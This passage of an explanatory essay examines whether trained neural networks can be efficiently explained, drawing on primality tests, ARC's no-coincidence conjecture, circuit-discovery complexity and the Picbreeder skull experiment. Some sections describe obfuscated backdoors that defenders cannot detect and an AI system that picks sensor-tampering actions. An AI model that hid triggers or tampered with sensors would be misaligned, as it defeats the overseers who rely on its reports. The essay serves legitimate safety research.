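output ≈ 2x + 2x × Δ₁ + x × Δ₂.

The starting weights determine the functions 2x and x that multiply the changes, and training sets only how much of each to add. Mathematicians call the set of functions reachable in this way the *tangent space*. For the output to be 6 when x is 2, the changes must satisfy 4 + 4Δ₁ + 2Δ₂ = 6. This equation has two unknowns, so it has many solutions. Gradient descent on the approximate network reaches Δ₁ = 0.4 and Δ₂ = 0.2, which gives weights of 1.40 and 2.20. The real network ended at about 1.36 and 2.20, so the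 approximation is already good for this tiny example.

If large networks learned like this, the pool wouldn't threaten the argument. The random draw would fix one function for each weight, and training would set how much of each function to use. ARC's network with an untrained first layer has this form, so the explainer can update its advice by adding up known contributions. But readers of the essay report that networks trained in this restricted way generally perform somewhat worse than ordinary ones, and that researchers have mostly compared them on fairly easy problems. The tangent-space approximation also can't explain how neurons come to detect new things, because it treats the function each neuron computes as fixed. It therefore covers the part of training that an analyst could follow most easily.

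### When the only reason is selection

Training may sometimes pick out random structure that works only by chance. Suppose someone generates 2²⁰ (about a million) random networks and tests each on the same 20 yes-or-no questions. If each network's answers are like coin flips, it has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of getting all 20 right. On average, one network will succeed, and there is a 63% chance that at least one does.

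An analyst who takes a winning network apart will find no mechanism that accounts for its success. There are 20 bits of surprise, since 20 coin flips came out right, and the search supplied 20 bits of selection. By the standard of surprise accounting, it is a complete explanation to say that someone tried a million networks and kept one that happened to fit.

If selection alone explains the winning network's success, the network should be right half the time on new inputs, because the search looked at only 20 answers and had no influence on the rest. Testing the winner on fresh inputs should confirm this. If it got 90% of them right, selection would be a bad explanation, because selecting on 20 old answers can't by itself produce success on new ones.

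Whether such success is likely depends on which networks were in the pool. Suppose one network in 1,024 follows the true rule behind the answers, and the others' answers are still like coin flips. Among a million networks, about 1,024 succeed because they follow the rule and about one succeeds by luck, so a randomly chosen successful network will almost certainly be right on new inputs too. In surprise accounting, the explanation "it follows the rule" takes only 10 bits and leaves no surprise, so the total is 10 bits instead of 20.

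In the intermediate case, only one network in a million follows the rule, so the pool contains on average one rule-follower and one lucky guesser. Both fit all 20 answers, and each explanation takes 20 bits. Someone who knows only how the search worked should expect 75% accuracy on new inputs, the average of 100% and 50%. To predict more accurately, they have to look inside the selected network or test it further. A record of selection is therefore a good explanation only together with a good description of the pool. Random ReLU networks tend toward simple functions, so they are a different pool from coin flips.

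Selection can also explain a network's average output. Suppose each of a million networks gives random yes-or-no answers to 10,000 inputs, and someone keeps the one that outputs yes most often. A typical network outputs yes about 50% of the time, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The highest of the million should be about 4.8 standard deviations above the mean, at 52.4%. Anyone who knows about the search can predict this figure without finding a mechanism, but an estimator that lacks this information will give 50%. This is why the Alignment Research Center wants the advice to include such a fluke when the training process caused it.

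Gradient descent makes selection harder to account for because it doesn't choose from a list of finished networks. It can apply far more selection than the number of attempts would suggest, like the local search that found the 40-bit program in four parts. A large network could also use thousands of small accidents in its starting weights to fit thousands of unrelated answers. Each accident would still be explained by its usefulness for an answer in the training data, but in practice the analyst has to separate how much of the network's success comes from accidents and how much comes from a rule. Performance on new inputs shows roughly how much each contributes, but not which weights are responsible.

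If a network fits its training data by luck, its behavior on other inputs should follow the usual rates for the pool it was selected from, because the selection was based only on the training data. This matters for safety because a harmful behavior that appears far more often than those rates, on inputs unlike any in training, must have some other cause. An analyst who explains the behavior only by saying "it was selected" has overlooked that cause.

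### What an honest draw could hide

Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who controls the random draw can hide behavior in a network that no efficient test will find. Nobody chooses the numbers in an honest draw, so such behavior would have to arise by chance. If a hidden trigger required 200 particular bits in the weights, the chance of drawing them would be about 1 in 10⁶⁰. Even if a trillion different designs worked equally well, the chance would still be only about 1 in 10⁴⁸.

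Starting weights that really are drawn at random can still hide something, though it is weaker than a planted trigger. If a random network has 100 outputs that behave like independent coin flips, about one input in 2¹⁰⁰ makes all of them negative, and there may be no practical way to find such an input. But anyone can calculate how rare these inputs are, as with the inputs that satisfy Jane Street's network, so the draw hides only which inputs they are. An attacker who plants a trigger also knows the input and can use it.

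Counting particular designs doesn't settle the matter entirely, because a random network might have some strange property that nobody thought to list. ARC's *computational no-coincidence conjecture* addresses whether such a property would always leave a trace, and Dunbar and Aaronson want to extend it to neural networks. The original version concerns random reversible circuits, which scramble a string of binary digits so that no two inputs give the same output. If the strings have 30 digits, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and each has a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros. One would expect roughly a thousand such cases, and the chance of there being none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵.

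The conjecture is that whenever a circuit has no such cases, a reasonably short piece of advice exists that lets an efficient checker recognize it. For 99% of random circuits, no advice should make the checker accept. If the conjecture is true, a coincidence this extreme always has a detectable reason. Dunbar and Aaronson think that if it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common and people should expect to find them inside AI models.

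Dunbar and Aaronson's version for networks uses tanh, n outputs and all 2ⁿ inputs made of +1s and −1s. The property is that no input makes every output negative. As written, this property isn't rare enough. If the outputs behave like coin flips, each input has a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of making them all negative, so the expected number of such inputs is one, and about 37% of random networks would have none by chance. A checker can't accept all of those and also reject 99% of random networks. Using fewer outputs would fix the problem without changing the idea. Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

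The case for treating truly random weights as harmless noise is strongest for networks that use each weight only once per input. A recurrent network repeatedly applies the same weights to its own results, so the effects of a small accident in the weights can build up. Gliders in Conway's Game of Life show how repeating a simple rule can organize random material. The Alignment Research Center expects interesting structure to arise much more readily in random recurrent networks than in the kind it has studied so far, partly because recurrent networks can carry out any computation. It has no estimator for them yet, and thinks finding one might be major progress toward an estimator for computations in general.

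## When analyzing a thing is harder than finding it

Finding a network and analyzing it are different computational problems. Training has to lower a loss, whereas an analyst has to deduce behavior from weights, and no general theorem relates the difficulty of the two tasks. Mathematics has many examples of things that are much easier to produce than to analyze. Someone can therefore accept that gradient descent takes small local steps and still reject premise 3, that explaining a step takes about as much work as making it.

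### One-way functions

A *one-way function* f is easy to compute and hard to reverse. Suppose someone picks a random string x of n binary digits and reveals only f(x), and an efficient algorithm tries to find any input that gives the same output. The function is hard to reverse if, as n grows, every such algorithm's chance of success shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of cryptography depends on them.

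Multiplying two primes is the standard candidate for a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse. Anyone can work out on paper that 89 × 97 = 8,633. Someone who sees only 8,633 and tries the primes in order needs 24 divisions to find a factor. For two primes of 300 digits each, schoolbook multiplication takes about 90,000 single-digit multiplications, which a computer does almost instantly. Trying the primes in order would take more than 10²⁹⁰ divisions. Faster methods are known, but none would finish in a realistic time on an ordinary computer.

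This doesn't yet refute the argument, because we can explain a function without being able to reverse it. SHA-256 is a hash function that outputs 256 bits. Christiano and colleagues ask whether any 256-bit input has a hash of all zeros. If the outputs behave like independent random strings, each of the 2²⁵⁶ inputs has a 1 in 2²⁵⁶ chance, so the probability that at least one works is about 63%. Nobody knows how to find such an input, but the estimate doesn't require finding one. A one-way function undermines the argument only if predicting the network's behavior requires the part that is hard to recover.

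In the factoring example, the person who did the multiplication can write down "89", and anyone can check it with one division. But someone who finds a composite number without knowing its factors, as with the random 600-digit numbers earlier, has no factor to write down.

Similarly, even a complete log of a training run won't directly provide a fact that training never computed. Each step calculates which small changes would lower the loss, but that calculation may not involve the reason they lower it. In the parity networks it did, because the slopes were larger for the relevant bits. If training reaches a network whose success depends on something like an unknown factorization, the log will record the weights improving but not the factors.

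### Running the Fermat test on 561

The Fermat test, which worried Christiano most, is a small example of a procedure that works even though its steps don't make clear why. To test n, it picks a random number a smaller than n and accepts n as prime if dividing aⁿ by n leaves the remainder a.

For n = 561 and a = 2, the power to compute is 2⁵⁶¹. Since 561 = 512 + 32 + 16 + 1, this is the product of 2⁵¹², 2³², 2¹⁶ and 2. Squaring repeatedly and keeping only the remainder after division by 561 gives 460 for 2¹⁶, 103 for 2³² and 103 again for 2⁵¹². The product 103 × 103 × 460 × 2 leaves a remainder of 2, so 561 passes even though it is not prime (561 = 3 × 11 × 17).

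Testing a second value of a exposes many such mistakes. For example, 341 = 11 × 31 passes with a = 2 but fails with a = 3, which leaves a remainder of 168. But 561 passes for every a. Composite numbers with this property are called Carmichael numbers. There are seven below 10,000, compared with 1,229 primes.

Primes pass the test because of Fermat's little theorem. If p is prime and doesn't divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. Multiplying by a gives aᵖ, which leaves the remainder the test requires.

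For 561, the theorem applies separately to the factors 3, 11 and 17. If none of them divides a, then a² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, as does a¹⁰ when divided by 11 and a¹⁶ when divided by 17. Since 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, a⁵⁶⁰ also leaves a remainder of 1 in all three cases, so a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a. If a factor does divide a, then a⁵⁶¹ and a both leave 0 for that factor. Either way, a⁵⁶¹ and a have the same remainder for 3, 11 and 17, and therefore also for 561.

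A composite number n passes the test for every a if no prime divides n twice and, for each prime factor p, p − 1 divides n − 1. A prime n meets this condition trivially because its only prime factor is n itself, while a Carmichael number has several prime factors, and p − 1 happens to divide n − 1 for each of them.

The test's overall behavior is easy to explain. About one number in ln n near n is prime, all the primes pass, and almost no other numbers do. But this explanation doesn't give us a way to tell whether a particular number passed because it is prime. That matters when someone searches for unusual cases. For example, no number above 3 that is divisible by 3 is prime, so a program searching for one that passes the test will return a composite number, 561.

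The Alignment Research Center worries about an AI system that searches for actions in the same way. Suppose the system predicts what cameras and other sensors will show after each action, and picks an action whose prediction looks good. The prediction may look good because the outcome is good, or because the action tampers with the sensors. In the center's post on telling mechanisms apart, Christiano considers that the two cases might be related like primes and Carmichael numbers, and that nobody might have a better test. The system could then tamper with the sensors without containing anything that represents the difference between the two cases.

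### From the Fermat test to better ones

Better primality tests do exist. The Miller–Rabin test, from the 1970s, looks at how the remainder comes to be 1. For 561, it writes 560 as 16 × 35, starts with 2³⁵ and squares four times. The remainders are

263, 166, 67, 1, 1.

If n is prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 when divided by n are 1 and n − 1. But 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 can't be prime. The calculation also gives factors of 561, because 67 − 1 shares the factor 33 with it and 67 + 1 shares the factor 17. According to the online notes *Primality Tests*, any composite number passes one round of the test with a probability of at most 1/4, so ten rounds reduce the chance of a mistake to less than one in a million. The notes add that Carmichael numbers are always easy to factor.

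These tests can still err, though very rarely. *Uncertainty can be Better than Certainty* (Brent, 2010) describes an error-free test that Agrawal, Kayal and Saxena found in 2002. It relies on the fact that n is prime exactly when it divides every coefficient in the expansion of (X + 1)ⁿ except the first and last. For 561, one of the coefficients is 29,269,240, which isn't divisible by 3 and so isn't divisible by 561. The full expansion would take far too long to write out for a large number, so the test checks a shortened version.

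The Miller–Rabin test needs hardly any arithmetic beyond the Fermat test's. One common way to calculate 2⁵⁶⁰ passes through 2³⁵, 2⁷⁰, 2¹⁴⁰ and 2²⁸⁰, so the evidence against 561 can already be among the intermediate results. An analyst who watched the calculation would see that 2¹⁴⁰ leaves a remainder of 67 when divided by 561, but to recognize what that means, the analyst would need a fact about the square roots of 1 that the Fermat test never uses.

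More than 300 years passed between Fermat's theorem and the tests of the 1970s. An automatic method for strengthening tests would have had to find the improvement without using any facts about numbers, which Christiano considered a lot to ask. Even a very short description of the required change wouldn't fully solve the problem, because gradient descent might still find the weak test more easily than the change.

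Other examples are more encouraging. The determinant of a 2 × 2 table with rows (a, b) and (c, d) is ad − bc. It is 0 for the rows (2, 3) and (4, 6), because both products are 12 and cancel. It is also 0 for the rows (2, 0) and (5, 0), because both products contain a zero. To tell these cases apart, someone can replace the nonzero entries with new random numbers and recalculate the determinant. A zero caused by cancellation will almost certainly disappear, while one caused by the positions of the zero entries will remain. This works for tables of any size and requires no understanding of the particular table.

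### How likely a general method is

Christiano specified what would refute his conjecture that distinct mechanisms can always be told apart. Suppose a program outputs 1 on at least 10% of random inputs, and the best argument for this is that 10% of inputs have some property and every input with that property makes the program output 1. The program would be a counterexample if no comparably simple argument avoided the property and no efficient method could check whether a given input has it. The Fermat test isn't a counterexample because the property is being prime, which can be checked efficiently. In 2022 Christiano didn't know of any counterexample.

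He still gave a suitable version of the conjecture only about a 20% chance. A statement about all possible programs would have consequences throughout mathematics, and he had never seen one like it. Failing to find a counterexample was weak evidence, partly because "distinct mechanisms" had no exact definition. He could also easily imagine that a method for telling two mechanisms apart exists but no automatic search would find it, as with primes for most of their history.

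One reader replied that the Fermat test illustrates a network's lack of ability. If the training data contain no Carmichael numbers, the network can't learn that they differ from primes, and the remedy is better data. Christiano answered that the network may still predict correctly that a Carmichael number will pass the test, and so can find one by searching. He wasn't worried about kinds of tampering that a system can't predict, since the system wouldn't choose an action because of them.

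The same reader doubted that a realistic model of the world could have this flaw. The reader argued that a model that simulates physical events step by step would represent tampering differently from a good outcome, and that only a collection of shortcuts could leave the difference out. Christiano agreed that such a model would be bizarre and thought it should be possible to settle whether one could exist. But he didn't want to rule one out on the grounds that it wouldn't "know" what it is doing, because the word is too vague to support that conclusion.

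Benton also doubted that the conjecture holds for all programs. He was more hopeful about tampering, which might have special features that make it recognizable, though he wasn't sure what they were. Christiano still worried that even if a test exists, it might be hard to find. Primality was the only good example either of them had of this gap, and in that case people did eventually close it.

### The no-coincidence principle

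One reason for optimism is the belief that surprising facts have explanations. The mathematician Timothy Gowers formulated it as the *no-coincidence principle*: if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. Mathematicians expect each digit to make up 10% of the decimal expansion of π, though nobody has proved it. If the digit 3 made up 11%, they would expect to find out why.

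The reason can be an informal explanation rather than a proof. In a certain sense, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are more common than primes that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians understand informally why this should be true, but they can prove it only by assuming strong versions of the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture.

The principle also doesn't cover every coincidence. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, explains that if specifying a possibility takes 10 bits and each possibility should occur 1% of the time, there are about 1,000 possibilities, and roughly ten should occur by luck. An explanation would be needed only if many more than ten occurred.

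In 2023 ARC turned this into the exact conjecture about reversible circuits that Dunbar and Aaronson want to extend to neural networks, and Eric Neyman's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) sets it out. A circuit C takes a string of 3n binary digits and outputs another string of 3n digits. It has the property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture says that there is a verifier V, an algorithm that receives C and an advice string π and runs in polynomial time (at most some fixed power of the size of its input), such that

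- for every reversible circuit C with property P, there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V(C, π) = 1;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, there is no such π.

If a random circuit behaves like a random rearrangement of all the strings, its chance of having property P is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For 30-digit strings, this chance is the 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵ given earlier. Some circuits have the property anyway. For example, a circuit that flips every digit turns final zeros into final ones, and advice pointing this out should convince the verifier.

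A simpler version, about circuits that always output 1, was useless because a verifier needed no advice and could just run the circuit on a few random inputs. Property P avoids this problem because a circuit can violate it on so few inputs that sampling would never find one.

Advice doesn't have to prove that the circuit has the property. Suppose a circuit leaves the first n digits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible pattern. Whether an input violates the property then depends only on those 2n digits. Of the 2ⁿ ways to fill them so that they end in n zeros, about one on average gives an output that also ends in n zeros, so roughly 37% of such circuits have no violations. For these circuits, the advice can only point out that the first n digits are unchanged, and the lack of violations is otherwise luck. Since the verifier must accept every circuit with property P, it will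 presumably also accept many similar circuits without it.

Allowing these mistakes makes the conjecture much weaker than a claim about proofs. If the 99% were 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which says roughly that whenever a puzzle with easily checked solutions has no solution, there is a short proof that it has none. Most computer scientists think NP = coNP is false. *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* shows that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies much stronger versions of itself, so the exact figure of 99% may not matter much.

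The conjecture is only that π exists. It includes no method for finding π. Similarly, any nontrivial factor of a composite number is a short piece of advice that proves the number composite. Checking the factor takes a single division, but finding it may be infeasible. An obfuscated circuit with property P could likewise have good advice that only the person who obfuscated it could supply.

The conjecture therefore supports the first of Christiano's two bets, that explanations exist, but does not bear on the second. ARC's confidence in its research depends partly on the conjecture, and Neyman writes that a refutation might lead ARC to change direction. A proof would not show that what gradient descent produces is easy to explain. Neyman doesn't expect a proof, because it would have to rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. A specific verifier that seems to work would still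 be useful, since a search for explanations needs a way to check candidates.

### Learnable functions are defendable

The theorem closest to the optimistic view concerns backdoors, which are changes to a program that make it behave differently on a secret trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

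1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and a function f from some class.
2. A trigger is drawn at random from the distribution.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class, which must give a different answer from f on the trigger but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either f and a new random input, or f* and the trigger, each with a probability of 50%, and has to say which.

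A class is *efficiently defendable* if some polynomial-time defender can win as reliably as required whenever ε is small enough. How small ε must be can depend only polynomially on the input length and the required reliability. The trigger must be random because an attacker who knew it from the start could put a backdoor into f and remove it from f*, and the defender couldn't tell which was the original.

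A class of functions is *efficiently learnable* if a polynomial-time algorithm can use random inputs and their correct answers to produce a program that is very likely to be almost always right. The algorithm must work for every function in the class and every distribution of inputs. The theorem is that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable.

The proof gives the defender a practical procedure. Suppose the attacker may change the function's answers on one input in a million. The defender draws 200,000 random inputs, labels them with the function it received and learns a new function from them. The chance that the sample contains any changed input is at most 20%. If it contains none, the new function is learned entirely from f's answers, so it will probably agree with f on the trigger too. If it disagrees there with the function the defender received, that is evidence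 of a backdoor. The defender repeats this with new samples and takes the majority result.

This resembles premise 3 in that being able to find functions makes it possible to check them with a comparable amount of computation. But the defender only trains substitutes and compares answers, without ever analyzing the function.

For some classes, a defender can do better by looking inside the function. A decision tree checks one binary digit at a time, branching on each result until it reaches a leaf that gives the output. Suppose all inputs are equally likely, the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and the attacker may change the output on at most one input in 2⁴⁰. If the trigger reaches its leaf after d checks in f and d* checks in f*, then at least one input in 2^(d + d*) matches the trigger on every digit checked, and the two trees disagree on all such inputs. So d + d* must be at least 40.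 A random input has only about a 0.1% chance of reaching a leaf 20 or more checks deep in f, because there are at most 1,000 such leaves and each receives at most one input in 2²⁰. The trigger's leaf in f* is therefore almost certainly more than 20 checks deep. The defender can run the given tree once on the given input and raise the alarm if it goes that deep.

Christiano and colleagues call this kind of defense mechanistic, and had few examples of it. They describe one obstacle that doesn't require cryptography, a formula with a backdoor on a single input. Each of the formula's gates receives each possible combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs, so a defender who watches for unusual activity at individual gates would notice nothing. The defender could isolate a part that is almost never active by rewriting the formula in an equivalent form, but would have to know to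 do that.

Under the standard cryptographic assumptions that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, the class of polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without its secret key, and obfuscates a program that computes it. After learning the trigger, the attacker writes a second program with a modified key that computes the function everywhere except on the trigger, hardcodes a wrong answer there, and obfuscates this program too. Even when given the trigger, no efficient defender can tell the two obfuscated programs apart noticeably better than by guessing.

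A defender who also had the original key could compute the correct answer for the trigger and compare. Christiano and colleagues therefore hope, as in the rest of ARC's work, that access to the whole training process may be enough to detect a trigger despite any obfuscation. In their construction, though, the attacker has the key because they built the circuit from it. Training might produce something similar without a key.

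Even where defense is possible, it achieves much less than a full analysis. The defender only has to judge the input in front of it. It doesn't have to find the trigger, estimate how often the function misbehaves or account for its ordinary behavior. If a network learned by itself to behave badly in certain situations, those situations would also depend on its training data and design rather than on a randomly chosen trigger, and retraining might produce the same behavior again. For this reason, Christiano and colleagues find defenses based on learning unsatisfying as protection against a network that deceives its makers.

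The theorem's condition is also demanding. If cryptography is possible, the class of all functions that reasonably sized networks can compute doesn't meet it. Gradient descent succeeds on part of that class, and the theorem might apply to that part if someone could describe it and show that it is learnable in the required sense.

### Searching a network for a small circuit

Researchers who try to understand trained networks often look for a *circuit*, here a small group of neurons that accounts for some behavior. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) shows how hard this search is for networks made of simple layers.

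The basic problem is to find a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network on one particular input when all the other neurons are removed. Trying every group of neurons quickly becomes impractical, since there are about 17 trillion ways to choose 10 neurons out of 100. Adolfi and colleagues prove that deciding whether such a circuit exists is NP-complete, so no method solves the problem efficiently for all networks unless P = NP. The problem remains hard for shallow networks, and even when the circuit only has to be approximately the smallest.

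If the circuit must match the network on every possible input, the problem belongs to a class that researchers believe is harder still. This may explain why circuits that look right on a test set are often wrong on other inputs.

One easier version of the problem allows a circuit of any size but requires the analyst to name one neuron in it whose removal changes the output. The analyst can find such a circuit by deleting neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restoring the last one. This takes at most one run of the network per neuron. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that popular automated methods, which also remove components one after another, succeed mainly at finding circuits of this kind, which may contain many superfluous neurons.

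None of these results shows whether trained networks are hard to analyze. A problem can be NP-hard even if only some cases are hard, and the proofs construct such cases by encoding another difficult problem in a network's weights. Gradient descent may never produce networks like that. Programs that solve logical constraints can often solve large practical cases of NP-complete problems, although they failed on Jane Street's network, which people had built around a hash function. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks could have a structure that makes circuits easy to find, but think the experimental evidence so far is against it. That evidence is mostly that existing methods give inconsistent or inaccurate results, which could also mean that the methods are poor.

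The problem they study also differs from the one in the argument. The difficulty comes from requiring a small circuit, since the entire network always reproduces its own behavior. ARC allows an explanation as large as the network if it makes mechanistic estimates possible. The searches also start from the finished weights, with no record of training.

ARC's current research avoids worst cases by requiring accuracy only on average. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* proposes that for every network architecture, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling on average over random weights. An estimator could meet this standard and still fail on every obfuscated network, because random weights almost never form one. It could also fail on trained networks, which are just as rare, unless the explainer supplies the structure that training added.

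## Obscurity that arises by accident

Jane Street's designers wanted their network to be hard to analyze, but the loss that gradient descent follows neither rewards nor penalizes obscurity. An obscure network gets the same loss as a clear one with the same outputs, so training could produce a network that takes more work to analyze than it took to find. This would be *accidental obfuscation*, meaning obscurity that training produces although nothing selected for it.

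Many trained networks are untidy. They use more parts than the task needs, or mix up parts that have unrelated jobs. An untidy network is not necessarily obscure, because it may be easy to untangle. Most of the evidence concerns untidiness, and how much we can infer from it about obscurity varies from case to case.

### How training makes a mess

The simplest source is a lack of pressure, because the loss measures only outputs. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, show how much this leaves open with the function |x|, which removes the minus sign from negative numbers. A tidy network computes it as

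k × (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)), with k = 1.

The weight k sets the slope on both sides, so raising it to 1.1 gives 1.1 × |x| everywhere. Most networks that learn the function from scratch fit it only on the range they were trained on, and changing one of their weights usually spoils the symmetry. The two kinds of network have almost the same loss.

The loss can even leave serious mistakes in place. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on why small changes to an input can fool a network, describes a network trained to tell which of two concentric spheres a point was on, in a space with many dimensions. The spheres had radius 1 and 1.3. The network's boundary between the two answers was an ellipsoid, which should have passed between the spheres in every direction. After training on a million points, the network made no errors on 10 million samples, yet most of the ellipsoid's axes were too short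 or too long. A typical point's distance from the center is spread over all the dimensions, so the errors in the axes average out. The network misclassifies only points that lie almost exactly along one of the bad axes, and random sampling practically never produces one. The network still isn't obscure, because an analyst can calculate the axes from the weights.

Obscurity also arises when crude rules accumulate. If a crude rule lowers the loss a little, gradient descent will adopt it, then adopt another to cover some of the cases where the first fails. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues reported in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" of this kind. They labeled one neuron with two rules, one for results between 4 and 6 and one for results that match the digits 005. The answers this neuron promotes most strongly are "5", "005" and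 "05".

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) collects more examples. When the language model Claude added 36 and 59, it relied partly on a rule that a number around 40 plus a number around 50 is around 92. This is a poor way to add, but combined with the fact that the answer must end in 5, it is enough to identify 95. A network that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello tracked the board using rules that each covered a few particular squares, rather than the general rules of the game.

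A bag of heuristics may have no short description, but it doesn't clearly undermine the argument that efficient search finds structure that can be explained efficiently. Each rule lowers the loss by itself, so an analyst who follows the training run could add the rules to the explanation one at a time. This becomes harder if the rules interact. A thousand rules form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, and an analyst who had to check them all would soon fall behind the training run.

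Networks also store several features in the same neurons, which is called *superposition*. A feature is some property of the input, such as whether a text is in French. For example, a network with two neurons can store five features by assigning each one a direction in the plane, with 72 degrees between neighbors. Reading off one feature when only its neighbor is present then gives cos 72° ≈ 0.31 instead of 0, and a ReLU with a suitable threshold removes this error. The scheme works as long as features are rarely present together. No neuron then has a single meaning, but this is a side effect of storing more features than there are neurons. An analyst who knows the five directions can separate the features again, but how hard the directions are to find in a network with millions of features is an open question.

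The last source is scaffolding. Builders put up a stone arch on a wooden frame and take the frame away once the last stone is in place. Someone who sees only the finished arch can't find an order in which the stones would have stayed up by themselves. Something similar could happen in a network that computes its answer as

a × (old method) + (1 − a) × (new method),

with a close to 1 at first. As the new method gets more accurate, reducing a reduces the loss, until the network no longer uses the old method. Many training runs also apply *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, so the unused part then fades away. If the new method could only form while the old one was doing the work, an analyst may find no partial version of it that works alone.

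The best-known case of such a replacement is *grokking*, in which a network first memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the rule behind them. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a small transformer on division modulo 97. In this arithmetic 1/2 is 49, because 2 × 49 is 98, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 97. The network got at least 99% of its training problems right in less than 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on other problems stayed near 0% for tens of thousands of steps and reached 99% only after about 79,000. Earlier work by Neel Nanda and colleagues on a similar network suggested that training ends with a cleanup, in which the leftover memorizing parts disappear.

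Here the scaffolding was the messy part, and the network became more regular without it. Sheppard and colleagues also found blurred versions of the final regular patterns well before the network could solve new problems. So grokking shows that training removes whole mechanisms, but it is not an arch, because the new method had visible halfway stages. Larger networks may contain arches, but nobody has found a clear one.

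### Two networks that draw the same skull

It is hard to judge how messy a network is without a tidy one to compare it with. Kumar and colleagues found tidy networks on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and picked one or more as parents, and the site produced a new generation from them with random changes. Visitors could publish pictures they liked, and others could breed from those. People had no overall goal and followed whatever looked interesting, and over time they bred recognizable skulls, butterflies and apples.

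Each picture came from its own small neural network, which takes a pixel's position and outputs its color. Running the network on every pixel draws the picture. Each neuron inside the network can be drawn the same way, by plotting its value at every pixel, which gives a complete record of what it does.

Kumar and colleagues took a network that generates an image of a skull and rearranged it into standard layers without changing what it computes. Then they gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it to reproduce the image. After 100,000 steps of gradient descent on all 65,536 pixels, its output looked identical to the original.

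In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and different neurons correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. The network contains only 24 distinct patterns. The trained network builds the two sides of the skull separately, and its picture becomes symmetric only at the output, after twelve layers. Many of its neurons show fine, irregular patterns that don't resemble any part of a skull.

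Kumar and colleagues call this a *fractured entangled representation*, and its opposite a *unified factored representation*. It is fractured because one idea, such as the shape of an eye socket, is stored in several disconnected places, and entangled because parts that should be independent affect each other.

They then changed single weights to see how the picture changed. In the evolved skull network, one weight opened and closed the mouth, and another made the skull wink. In an evolved apple network, a single weight swung the stem from side to side. In the network trained to produce the same skull, changing any weight distorted the picture in a meaningless way. The evolved and trained networks for the butterfly and the apple differed in the same way. The published figures show selected weights, but Kumar and colleagues released the results for all of them.

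Kumar and colleagues tested whether the trained network's features were tidy combinations of neurons, which wouldn't show up in any single neuron. Examining the main directions in which each layer's values vary made the network look only slightly more organized. When they changed whole groups of weights in random directions, the evolved skull still changed in sensible ways, unlike the trained one. Networks with only ReLUs were just as messy.

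They attribute this to the order of discovery. In the evolved skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before anything looked like a skull, and everything later was built on it. Gradient descent was optimizing for the finished picture from the start, so nothing pushed it to establish symmetry first. The fixed target may matter more than the method of search, because Woolley and Stanley found in 2011 that Picbreeder's own evolutionary algorithm, when given a fixed target picture and no human judges, produced networks with considerably more neurons and connections than the originals.

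### What the skull does and doesn't establish

The experiment shows that low loss doesn't guarantee a tidy network, and that a much tidier one can exist. It is less clear what else it shows, because it compares three pictures, each drawn by a network that had been bred over many generations by people who probably favored symmetry. A tidy solution was therefore certain to exist for every target. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, call the evidence limited for this reason. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) describes a rebuilt Picbreeder with AI models as the judges, which might have supplied an independent test, but the paper aims to reproduce the conditions of the original site, not the quality of its networks.

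Do and colleagues also found that gradient descent does better with the right architecture. When they kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network and retrained the other weights, many neurons became symmetric. They got a similar effect by training an ordinary dense network and repeatedly deleting neurons that nearly duplicated others in the same layer, which reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343. Pruning to the same size with three standard methods didn't help by the researchers' measure, which is the share of weights that can change slightly while an AI model still recognizes the picture. The best number of layers differed for each picture. Even the best trained networks remained only partly organized.

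Sheppard and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the skull experiment, changed the loss instead. They trained a second network to compress and reconstruct the activity of the first one's neurons, and penalized the first network when the reconstruction was poor. Since regular patterns are easier to compress, this penalty directly favors them. On the butterfly, it produced visibly more regular neurons and nearly the same output. On division modulo 97, the network learned the general rule in about twelve times fewer steps than with weight decay alone. That count leaves out the training of the second network, so the saving in computation is smaller. Still, at least part of the irregularity seems to come from the loss people choose for gradient descent to minimize.

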